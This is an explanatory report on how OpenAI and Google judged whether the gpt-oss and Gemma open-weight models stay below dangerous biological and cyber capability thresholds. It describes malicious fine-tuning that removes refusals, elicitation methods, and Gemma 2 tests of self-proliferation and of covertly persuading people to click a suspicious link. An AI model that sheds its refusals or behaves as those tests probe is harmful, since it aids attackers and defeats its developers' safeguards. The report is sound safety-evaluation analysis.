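# Did gpt-oss and Gemma stay below dangerous capability thresholds? The evidence since release

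## What was released, and what is a dangerous capability threshold?

gpt-oss is OpenAI's family of open-weight language models, and Gemma is Google's. A language model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that fix how the model answers. OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their flagship products, ChatGPT and Gemini, on their own servers: customers send in questions and never touch the model itself. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter it, and nobody can recall it.

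Both companies also publish safety frameworks that set dangerous capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of ability at which a model could add substantially to severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it said that the larger model stayed under the company's threshold even after its own researchers had retrained it for harmful tasks. Google has published less about Gemma, but has said broadly the same thing. The value of these below-threshold claims depends a good deal on how the threshold is worded and who applies it.

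### The models

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. They were the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). They have 116.8 billion and 20.9 billion parameters respectively, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI stored most of the parameters at about four bits each, so the larger model fits on a single data-centre graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one on a machine with 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b scored close to o4-mini, one of its hosted models at the time, on general reasoning tests. Both models work only with text, though they can search the web and run code.

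Gemma is older than gpt-oss and mostly smaller. Google released the first Gemma models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 21 February 2024, according to its release log, *Gemma releases* (2024). Gemma 3 followed in March 2025, in sizes from 1 to 27 billion. Gemma 4 came out on 2 April 2026 in four sizes, under a more permissive licence than its predecessors, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026). The two largest have 26 and 31 billion parameters. The two smallest, which Google built for phones, use about 2.3 and 4.5 billion parameters when they run, according to TechWyse's *Google DeepMind Releases Gemma 4 Open Models Under Apache 2.0 License*.

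Gemma models are small but widely used. Google's launch post, *Gemma 4*, reported that people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times since the first generation and made over 100,000 variants of them. It also reported that the 31-billion-parameter version ranked third among all open models on Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes on chat answers.

### Why published weights change the safety question

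A company that hosts its model can monitor requests, block them, ban accounts, retrain the model when someone finds a weakness, or shut it down. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety framework in force when gpt-oss came out, sorts defences against malicious users along these lines. Either the model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse), or monitors catch the misuse in time, or the company gives access only to people it trusts.

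None of these safeguards can be enforced once someone has downloaded the model. OpenAI cannot monitor a copy of gpt-oss that runs on somebody's own computer, and the smallest Gemma 4 models run entirely offline on a phone. Developers also can't limit access to trusted users, because anyone can download the weights. Whoever has the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples they choose. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of graphics-card time to train gpt-oss-120b, and people who fine-tune it get the trained model for free.

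OpenAI also cannot withdraw the model after release. Even if it deleted the files from every site that offers them, copies already downloaded would still work. The OpenAI model card acknowledges that determined attackers can retrain the released model, and that OpenAI can neither add protections nor revoke access. A company can correct a misjudgement about a hosted model once somebody notices it, but a misjudgement about published weights is permanent. A safety assessment of published weights therefore also has to hold up against every technique for getting more out of a model that anyone invents later.

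That leaves the model's own ability as the only remaining limit on what a hostile user can do with it, so a model that can't give an attacker useful help poses little risk, whoever has a copy.

### Refusal and ability

A refusal is a trained habit of declining harmful requests, and ability is what the model could do if it did not decline. From the outside, refusal can look the same as inability. A pharmacist who won't explain how to make a poison and a passer-by who doesn't know how both tell you nothing, but the pharmacist could change their mind and explain it.

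OpenAI tried to limit both the willingness and the ability of gpt-oss to help with harmful requests. It filtered harmful material, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, out of the text the models first learned from, and later trained them to refuse a wide range of requests and resist jailbreaks. Filtering is meant to reduce ability, since a model that has read less about a subject should know less about it. Retraining the model to answer every question will not by itself restore the missing knowledge, so an attacker who wants it must also train the model on specialist material. OpenAI therefore treats getting past refusals and optimising a model directly for harm as separate things an attacker might do.

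OpenAI's thresholds concern only what a model is able to do. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available scaffolding (the tools and control software around a model). It says the testing should include fine-tuning if it plans to release the weights. Testers call this effort to draw out a model's full ability elicitation. An uncensored derivative of gpt-oss, a copy altered so that it rarely refuses, does not contradict OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss stayed below the thresholds, because OpenAI already assumed that someone would make one.

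### High capability and the Critical Capability Levels

OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. The first two concern misuse by outsiders. Each area has two thresholds, High and, above it, Critical.

A model has High capability in biology if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, before the current generation of chatbots. OpenAI fears that models at this level could make terrorism with existing agents more frequent. Helping an expert develop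 a dangerous new agent falls under the Critical threshold.

In cybersecurity, High means that the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating entire operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in real operations. Helping a hacker write better code faster would not qualify unless the help amounted to automation.

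*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the biology threshold does not specify whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them, and calls the cybersecurity wording vague. The complaint about novices seems right. A model that helps one determined student in ten thousand make a working pathogen poses a very different risk from one that helps most of them, yet either might count as High, depending on who interprets the threshold.

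Google's equivalent is the Critical Capability Level (CCL), defined in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift in certain reference scenarios that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale". Uplift is how much better a person does a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had, and Google measures it against a world without generative AI. A model reaches the cybersecurity level when it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to produce additional expected harm at severe scale.

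OpenAI and Google define their thresholds slightly differently. OpenAI's biology threshold is based on what a person becomes able to do, which a trial could in principle test. Google's is based on expected harm, which also depends on how many people would try and how well defences would hold, and Google gives no figure for "severe". Google's claims are therefore harder for outsiders to check, even if they have the model.

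The wording above comes from version 3.1 of Google's framework, published on 17 April 2026, fifteen days after Gemma 4. Version 3.0 was in force when Gemma 4 launched, and version 2.0 when Gemma 3 did. The first Gemma models came out before Google had a framework. Google also writes its framework for "frontier" models, whose general abilities come near or exceed those of its other models. Gemma is well below Gemini, so the framework may not cover it, although Google says it may run a lighter check on models that are not at the frontier.

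### Who decides that a model has reached a level

OpenAI first runs automated tests on a model. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached the capability level being tested. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders, which can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies. OpenAI describes the determination as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so test scores alone do not decide it.

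OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group, which only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. Outside experts can give opinions, but nobody beyond OpenAI and its board has a vote. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b fell short of the indicative thresholds in all three areas, and the group concluded that the versions OpenAI had fine-tuned for harm did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity.

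Google gives less detail. An "appropriate governance function" decides whether the risk of a release is acceptable, and Google concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

OpenAI later applied a different standard of proof to Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra. It had reached that view the night before, from a few days of test results and expert assessments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, reported further tests and placed the model at Critical. OpenAI therefore acted on Astra as soon as it could not exclude the higher level, whereas it had concluded more confidently that gpt-oss "did not reach" High. When the evidence is thin, these two standards can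 give opposite answers about the same model.

OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, so its thresholds are likely to change. The April 2025 wording is still the fair standard for judging what OpenAI claimed about gpt-oss.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Suppose a free model can already guide a chemistry student through a dangerous procedure, and a company releases another that does it equally well. The new model adds almost nothing to what the student could already do, so its marginal risk is low. Its absolute risk, the total risk from its abilities regardless of what else is available, is as high as the first model's.

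OpenAI made both kinds of claim about gpt-oss. Its claim that the model stayed below High is close to absolute, because the baseline is the tools of 2021 and excludes other companies' recent models. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models in general, because in most of its tests at least one existing open model came close to the version of gpt-oss-120b that it had fine-tuned for harm. Many other open models were already available, and *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) described the release as partly a response to Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

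A model could pass a marginal test even if every model in the comparison were dangerous. A series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could also pass every time while absolute capability kept rising. Both frameworks still leave room for marginal reasoning. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that this does not meaningfully raise overall risk, that OpenAI says so publicly, and that it stays more protective than the rival. Google goes further on open models and may accept weaker protection of a model's weights, even at a CCL, if it judges that the benefits of releasing them outweigh the risks.

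### What could count against a below-threshold claim

The most direct evidence that OpenAI was wrong about biology would be a trial in which people with basic training could make a known biological agent using some version of gpt-oss, while similar people with the tools of 2021 could not. For cybersecurity, it would be a gpt-oss system breaking into a reasonably well-defended network from start to finish without human guidance. A real attack could also be evidence, if investigators could show that it depended on the model's help. High scores on proxy benchmarks, which are harmless tests that stand in for a dangerous ability, are weaker evidence, especially when the test differs a lot from the real task.

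OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what others may later get a model to do. The weights of gpt-oss have not changed since August 2025, but the tools around them have, so a claim that was true at release could since have become false. Which later observations could have shown a below-threshold claim to be false, and has anyone been in a position to make them?

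## How did OpenAI test gpt-oss before release?

OpenAI made three claims in its model card, and each needs its own evidence. It said that the default gpt-oss-120b is below High capability, that the version fine-tuned for harm is also below it, and that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

The claim about the default model means little by itself, because refusals can hide ability. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported that the released gpt-oss-120b scored 0% on one set of questions about making biological weapons, while the version OpenAI had fine-tuned for harm scored 71.5%. They objected that developers of earlier open models, including Gemma, had estimated harm by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe prompts.

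OpenAI fine-tuned only the larger model for harm because it is the more capable of the two. It later applied the result to gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of models derived from gpt-oss that classify content according to a written policy. According to the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, OpenAI added no biological or cybersecurity data when it trained these models, so it considered the earlier worst-case estimate still valid.

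OpenAI also did not try harmful fine-tuning for self-improvement. A model would reach High capability in this area if it helped every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would. Wallace and colleagues thought gpt-oss was not close to this threshold, and that more training would add little because the original training already included so much software and research work.

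### Building the worst-case model

Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b further to make it as capable as possible at harmful tasks, a method they called malicious fine-tuning (MFT). They imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, has good training infrastructure, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on computing time, but could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

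The main technique was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI used the reinforcement-learning system it uses for its own reasoning models, a system few attackers could match. The threat model leaves some people out. METR, an independent evaluator that reviewed the method, gave the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the weights for others to build on.

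The researchers easily removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its ability on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The ease was unsurprising, since uncensored versions of earlier open models were already in circulation.

For biology, the researchers then trained the model to use a web browser, because OpenAI had earlier found that browsing substantially raises scores on biology tests. They combined public and private sets of biology and chemistry questions, including a private set on tacit knowledge that OpenAI had made with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. In early experiments, the model lagged experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, so the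 researchers had o3, one of OpenAI's hosted reasoning models, insert errors into real protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them. They noted that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of this material, so the result should overstate what a novice could do alone.

For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which are hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden string. These were of high-school, college or unclassified difficulty and covered areas such as cryptography, web applications and the analysis of compiled programs. The model worked in a Linux terminal with standard hacking tools installed. It could also browse the web, but the researchers blocked every site they could find that published solutions. They reserved the professional-level challenges for the final test.

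### Results in biology

Wallace and colleagues ran four main biology tests on the released model, the MFT version, a version of o3 without refusals, and three rival open-weight models. The rivals all came from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. Scores are percentages.

| Test | gpt-oss as released | gpt-oss after MFT | Best rival open model | o3 | Expert bar |
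|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1) | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1) | 32.2 | 36.4 |
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 80 |
| Gryphon Free Response | 0 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen 3) | 72.0 | about 20 |

Each of the 108 questions in ProtocolQA describes a published protocol containing a serious error and the failed result, and the model must explain how to fix it. Wallace and colleagues describe the 54% bar as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. In the model card, OpenAI calls the same figure a consensus of 19 PhD scientists and puts the median scientist at 42%. The MFT model scored well below both figures. Its extra training in finding errors had raised its score by less than two points, or about two questions.

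For TroubleshootingBench, a new benchmark, PhD biologists wrote out protocols that they had used in the lab and that could not be found online, then devised three errors for each. OpenAI kept 52 of more than 100 protocols. Twelve PhD experts answered one question per protocol, and their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, became the bar. With only twelve people, that is roughly the third-best score, so a different group could have moved the bar by several points. The MFT model scored almost eleven points below it.

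The tacit-knowledge test has multiple-choice questions about things people usually learn by working in a field or trying a procedure. Its 80% bar is the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. A single PhD expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, according to the model card, and every model in the table scored higher than that. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the MFT model was one point better than o3 on this test, but o3 is ahead in both their chart and the model card.

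Gryphon Free Response covers the five stages of making a biological weapon, from idea to release, and another language model grades the long written answers. The MFT model scored more than three times as high as the experts, and so did every rival model once the researchers got past its refusals. Experts who score 20% on a test where chatbots score 70% are probably losing marks for not recalling scattered facts, so the gap is weak evidence of who would do better in a laboratory.

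SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, ran four more tests. They covered a set of dangerous pathogens, common methods in molecular biology, virology troubleshooting, and expertise that only a few specialists have. The virology test was limited to 101 questions without images because gpt-oss cannot process images, and the specialist test had 70 open-ended questions. On average, the MFT model did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. SecureBio also tried the model on longer design tasks and tested it manually, and judged it less reliable and less thorough than o3 overall.

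### Halving the biology data made little difference

Besides filtering out hazardous text, OpenAI gave several biology-related datasets about half their usual weight in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. To test whether this limited the model's knowledge, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but was trained without these cuts. After removing refusals from both models, they found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

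Filtering the data therefore seems to have offered little protection. Wallace and colleagues also drew a more reassuring inference, that an attacker might gain little by training the model on the removed documents. Both conclusions rest on a comparison of two separately built models, which could differ in many other ways. The researchers were not fully convinced either, because they later listed further pre-training on those documents among the things that might have raised the scores.

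### Results in cybersecurity

MFT barely improved the model's hacking. The released gpt-oss never refused on the cybersecurity tests, so the researchers had no refusals to remove. Browsing also helped little, since the MFT model didn't try it in 74% of attempts and found something useful in only 4%. On professional CTF challenges, the gain was small enough to be noise, and in the model card the MFT model scored three points below o3. The MFT model lost time on slow commands, misread tool output and dropped promising approaches too early. It isn't obvious that more practice on hacking puzzles would fix any of these problems.

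OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model must chain several attack steps. In the hardest, the model had to break into an online shop through its database, find leaked passwords and move from machine to machine. OpenAI rated the other four as easy. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that some attempts succeeded with hints, but OpenAI wrote in the model card that no model solved any scenario even with hints.

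This is better evidence than any of the biology results. Wallace and colleagues think a cybersecurity professional could probably solve all five ranges. A system that fails at simulated attacks rated easy is unlikely to automate real ones against reasonably hardened targets. But because every model scored zero, the results can't show how far below the threshold a model is, or whether MFT had brought gpt-oss any closer.

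An attacker can also simply try again. The researchers measured how often the model solved a professional CTF challenge at least once in *k* attempts, and fitted this curve to the results:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here *p* is the chance of success in one attempt, and α reflects how similar the attempts are to one another. If every attempt were independent, α would be 1, and a hypothetical model with a 5% chance per attempt would need 27 attempts to reach a 75% chance of at least one success. If α were 0.5, because the model kept repeating the same mistakes, it would need about 730. For the real model, Wallace and colleagues estimated 367 attempts to reach 75%. They thought that many attempts could be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code for flaws on their own machines, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The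 estimate depends on the curve holding at far more attempts than they ran, and each attempt becomes cheaper as computing gets cheaper.

Other methods, such as training on successful solutions from a stronger model or having gpt-oss choose the best of several next steps, added no more than four points. Hosted models soon surpassed these scores. OpenAI's results on CTF challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Those were newer models, so the increase does not show that gpt-oss could be made to perform as well.

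### How much the biology verdict depends on o3

OpenAI argues that gpt-oss is below High in biology because o3 is below High and the MFT version of gpt-oss is no better than o3 overall. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group had put o3 below the threshold in all three areas. If that judgement was wrong, or if o3 was only just below the threshold, the conclusion about gpt-oss loses most of its support.

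There are reasons to doubt it. METR pointed out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time except ProtocolQA. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's safety tests, adds that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. It also says OpenAI never explained why such a model would not meaningfully help novices.

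OpenAI's treatment of ChatGPT Agent, a tool that browses the web and carries out tasks for the user, suggests that o3 was even closer to the High threshold. OpenAI launched the tool on 17 July 2025, nineteen days before it released gpt-oss. It was the first product OpenAI had classed as High for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card describes the decision as precautionary and says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the tool could meaningfully help a novice do severe harm. OpenAI took the same precaution with the reasoning version of GPT-5, according to the *GPT-5* system card. AI Lab Watch judged that ChatGPT Agent did about as well as o3 on OpenAI's dangerous capability tests. If so, OpenAI classed o3 as below High and ChatGPT Agent as possibly High despite their similar scores.

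This can be defended, because OpenAI can take precautions with a hosted product fairly easily by adding monitoring and launching anyway, while the same precaution would have meant cancelling the release of gpt-oss. But a mistake about gpt-oss is also permanent, which seems a reason to require a wider safety margin for it than for ChatGPT Agent.

The MFT model was about a point behind o3 on tacit knowledge, half a point behind on Gryphon Free Response and level with it on SecureBio's four tests. It was clearly behind only on ProtocolQA, by 11 points, and on TroubleshootingBench, by 6.5. The case that gpt-oss was safer than o3 therefore depends on its weakness at finding errors in laboratory work. One of OpenAI's outside reviewers recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the assessment because it imperfectly covers the real difficulties of troubleshooting. OpenAI kept it and said that dropping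 it would have left "a major gap". OpenAI was surely right, because without ProtocolQA o3 would have exceeded the expert baseline on every original biology test.

Troubleshooting is a sensible skill to consider when judging whether a model is below the threshold, because experiments fail for practical reasons and a novice without an experienced colleague gets stuck. A model that can diagnose about a quarter of the errors is a poor substitute for that colleague, and the small effect of targeted training suggests that an attacker could not easily fix this.

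A model can reach High by helping novices, even if it doesn't match an expert. A beginner who would spot almost none of the errors alone might gain a lot from a model that spots a quarter of them. OpenAI tested the model against experts, and no novices took part, so the size of that gain is unknown. The comparison with o3 does not show it either, because OpenAI's confidence about o3 rested on the same kinds of test.

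o3 is no longer close to the best available. In April 2026 SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 exceeded all expert human scores on its tests of biological knowledge. OpenAI defined High against a fixed baseline, though, so the progress of later models does not settle whether o3 was above or below it.

### The comparison with other open models

OpenAI gave the MFT model a browser and specialist training. In its own tests, OpenAI ran DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 without either, and used jailbreaks to get past their refusals. These models would presumably have scored higher with the same treatment, so gpt-oss's lead over them was probably smaller than the figures suggest. This helps OpenAI's case that gpt-oss adds little new.

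The lead was statistically significant on one test, TroubleshootingBench, where both the released and the MFT versions of gpt-oss did better than all three rivals. This was one of the two tests on which every model scored below the experts, and arguably the one closest to the obstacle a novice would face. Rivals matched gpt-oss more easily on Gryphon Free Response, where every open model could already reproduce the material. Wallace and colleagues therefore wrote that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

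The conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* words the conclusion differently, saying that the "net new harm" from the release is limited. The tests don't fully support that claim, because they measured abilities, and harm also depends on how many people use the model and what for. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that features such as ease of fine-tuning could make one model more dangerous than another with the same scores.

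The comparison also does not show that the absolute risk is low. DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2 might have come close to the High threshold after similar fine-tuning, but OpenAI lacked the capacity to test this. OpenAI still relied more on comparison with existing technology than in its previous releases, because it could not intervene after publishing the weights.

### What the fine-tuning may have missed

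Wallace and colleagues gave several reasons why they might not have brought out the model's full ability. Their training sets were fairly small and uneven, with plenty of cryptography puzzles but no real zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker. They gave the model only a browser or a terminal, although other researchers had found that models hack better with software that helps them track their progress and hand tasks to subordinate models. They said specialised hacking software or a combination of several models might also have helped.

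They also described their measurements as noisy. Some margins of error were several points wide, particularly in cybersecurity, which makes it hard to say whether two similar models really differ. Most of the tests were proxy benchmarks, and the models' ranking changed from one test to another.

Better tools seem the most serious of these gaps, because people can add them at any time without retraining gpt-oss. This gap matters more for hacking than for biology. The MFT model failed at hacking largely because it managed its tools and time badly, while in biology, asking many copies of the model and taking the most popular answer made no difference. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High threshold.

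### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, who has co-written papers on AI agents that exploit software flaws, to review the fine-tuning method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper and details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. The early results they saw came from a maliciously fine-tuned version of o4-mini, and OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after hearing their advice. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

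The advice improved the tests by prompting OpenAI to add the training data on faulty protocols and to create TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols the model could not have seen online. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI declined some suggestions, such as using best-of-N scaffolding, where the system picks the best of several attempts, across all the tests. It expected little gain from this.

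METR made 17 of the recommendations, and OpenAI counted 9 of them as adopted. METR had marked six as urgent, and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those and partly addressed the other. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

OpenAI only partly met one urgent request, which was for clear criteria for calling a model High. It first replied that the decision was a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders therefore know that the MFT model scored 28.2% on ProtocolQA, but not what score would have stopped the release, or whether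 any single score would have.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. METR reported that this did not change its conclusions and that it made one material edit. Its original passage about the criteria for High mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because it considers the content of pre-release drafts confidential.

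## What did Google claim about Gemma, and what did it test?

Google does not appear to have published a test of Gemma like OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss. Its evidence that Gemma poses little extreme risk is mostly in the safety sections of the technical reports it publishes with each generation. Each new report has included fewer results on dangerous abilities in those sections, while the models have become much more capable.

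### Gemma 2: weak at hacking, low knowledge of weapons

Google published its fullest results for Gemma 2, whose largest version had 27 billion parameters. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports "assurance evaluations" of several abilities relevant to extreme risks.

To test hacking ability, Google gave the 27-billion-parameter model three sets of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. The easiest set, InterCode-CTF, is public. Google wrote the second set and based the third on Hack The Box, a training site for hackers. CodeGemma is an earlier Gemma model for programming, and the two Gemini models are hosted.

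| Model | InterCode-CTF | Google's own set | Hack The Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 12 of 76 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34 of 76 | 1 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 28 of 76 | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62 of 76 | 4 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

Google left out the InterCode challenges that need internet access, so outsiders can't compare these scores with other developers' results. Still, a model that solves only one of the 26 harder puzzles is very unlikely to automate attacks on real networks. Google has published nothing as informative about the hacking ability of any later Gemma model.

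Gemma 2 was also poor at spotting security flaws in code. On three of the multiple-choice sets it scored between 53% and 63%, which Google considered close to guessing. Google then tested self-proliferation, the ability of a model to copy itself onto other machines and obtain the computing power to keep running. Gemma 2 completed 22 of the 45 intermediate steps but none of the ten full tasks, failing even the easiest, installing a Bitcoin wallet. It did better at persuasion. When Google secretly instructed it to get people to click a suspicious link, 34% of them did, about the same as with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

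The evidence on weapons is much thinner. Google gave the Gemma 2 models multiple-choice questions on biological, radiological and nuclear topics from an internal set, and questions on chemical hazards written by outside researchers. It concluded that the models' knowledge was "low" but published no scores or pass mark. If the questions are good, a low score is useful evidence, because a model that lacks the basic facts can't give much help. But an attacker can give a model the relevant documents, or let it search the web as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and a test of memorised facts doesn't measure what the model could do with that information.

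Google ran all these tests on the instruction-tuned models, which it had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It did not report how often they refused. Refusals may not have affected the hacking puzzle results much, since gpt-oss never refused in OpenAI's hacking tests.

Google's overall conclusion was only about marginal risk and did not depend on these scores. Google expected Gemma 2 to have "a negligible effect on the overall risk landscape" because larger and more powerful open models already existed.

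### Gemma 3: a "streamlined" set of tests

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that releasing weights is irreversible and therefore calls for rigorous risk assessment. Google nevertheless tested Gemma 3 less than Gemma 2, because it had adopted the heuristic that thoroughly testing a more capable model "often provides sufficient assurance for less capable ones". It ran a "streamlined" set of tests and reserved in-depth assessments of dangerous abilities for models that might pose a heightened risk.

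Google repeated only its multiple-choice tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, because Gemma 3 had improved in science and mathematics. It again found the models' knowledge "low" and again published no scores. It published no results on hacking, self-proliferation or persuasion.

The missing hacking results are the most noticeable gap, because Gemma 3 was also better at programming. The 27-billion-parameter version's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive coding problems, rose from 20.4% to 29.7%. Google described this model as comparable to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had solved 82% of the InterCode challenges, compared with 45% for Gemma 2. Gemma 3 might therefore have been much better than Gemma 2 at easy hacking puzzles. But there is little reason to think it was close to the cybersecurity CCL, since Gemini 1.5 Pro had solved none of the Hack The Box challenges.

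Google repeated the claim of a negligible effect for Gemma 3, but pointed to "larger powerful" open models instead of the "larger and more powerful" ones it had cited for Gemma 2. The new wording is more accurate, because only one open model, DeepSeek R1, ranked above Gemma 3 27B in the Arena rankings that Google printed. Lower-ranked open models may still have been better at dangerous tasks, but Google offered no comparison on such tasks.

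### Gemma 4: no weapons or hacking results

Google published the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) in July, three months after the first Gemma 4 models. It said that Gemma 4 undergoes the same safety evaluations as Gemini and that its testing upholds the commitments in the Frontier Safety Framework. The reported results cover only content safety, which includes material such as child sexual abuse, hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit text and dangerous instructions. Google reported "minimal policy violations" at every model size and large improvements over Gemma 3, but gave no figures for either.

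Google tested the models "without safety filters". Such filters are usually separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, so switching them off leaves the model's own refusals in place. A low rate of violations is therefore evidence only of how well Google trained Gemma 4 to refuse, not of its underlying ability. Wallace and colleagues' criticism of estimating harm from refusals applies more to Gemma 4 than to Gemma 2, whose hacking ability Google did measure.

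The results are not in Google's other documents either. In the Gemma 4 model card, Google DeepMind repeated the claim that Gemma received Gemini-level evaluations and again gave only content-safety findings. Unlike the cards for recent Gemini models, the Gemma 4 card has no separate frontier safety assessment covering weapons and cybersecurity. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's page of frontier safety reports listed one for Gemini 3 Pro but none for Gemma. On the Gemma 4 product page, Google promised the same "infrastructure security protocols" as for its proprietary models, but that promise concerns security, not dangerous abilities.

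It is unclear what Google meant by "the same" evaluations. It may have run its weapons and hacking tests on Gemma 4 and kept the results private, or it may have meant only the content-safety tests. The reference to the framework does not settle this. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said it intended to regularly evaluate its "most powerful frontier models". Under version 3.1, Google may give other models a lighter check, based on factors such as their size, origin and general benchmark scores. Google could therefore keep every commitment in the framework without testing Gemma 4 against any CCL.

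Gemma 4 also improved much more than Gemma 3 had. These are Google's scores for the largest version of each generation:

| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), % | 42.4 | 84.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive coding), % | 29.1 | 80.0 |
| Terminal Bench Hard (tasks on a computer's command line), % | 4.0 | 36.0 |

Google said it tested Gemma 3's knowledge of weapons because the model had become better at science. The largest model's GPQA score rose by 8 points from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, and by 42 points from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4. Even the larger of the two Gemma 4 phone models scored 58.6%, higher than the largest Gemma 3. By Google's reasoning, Gemma 4 needed the weapons tests more than Gemma 3 did.

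### When testing a stronger model is enough

Google's heuristic is sensible, and every developer with dozens of models needs something like it. It rests on the premises that the stronger model is below the threshold and that the weaker one is no better at the dangerous task in question. If both are true, the weaker model is below the threshold too, and testing it separately would add little.

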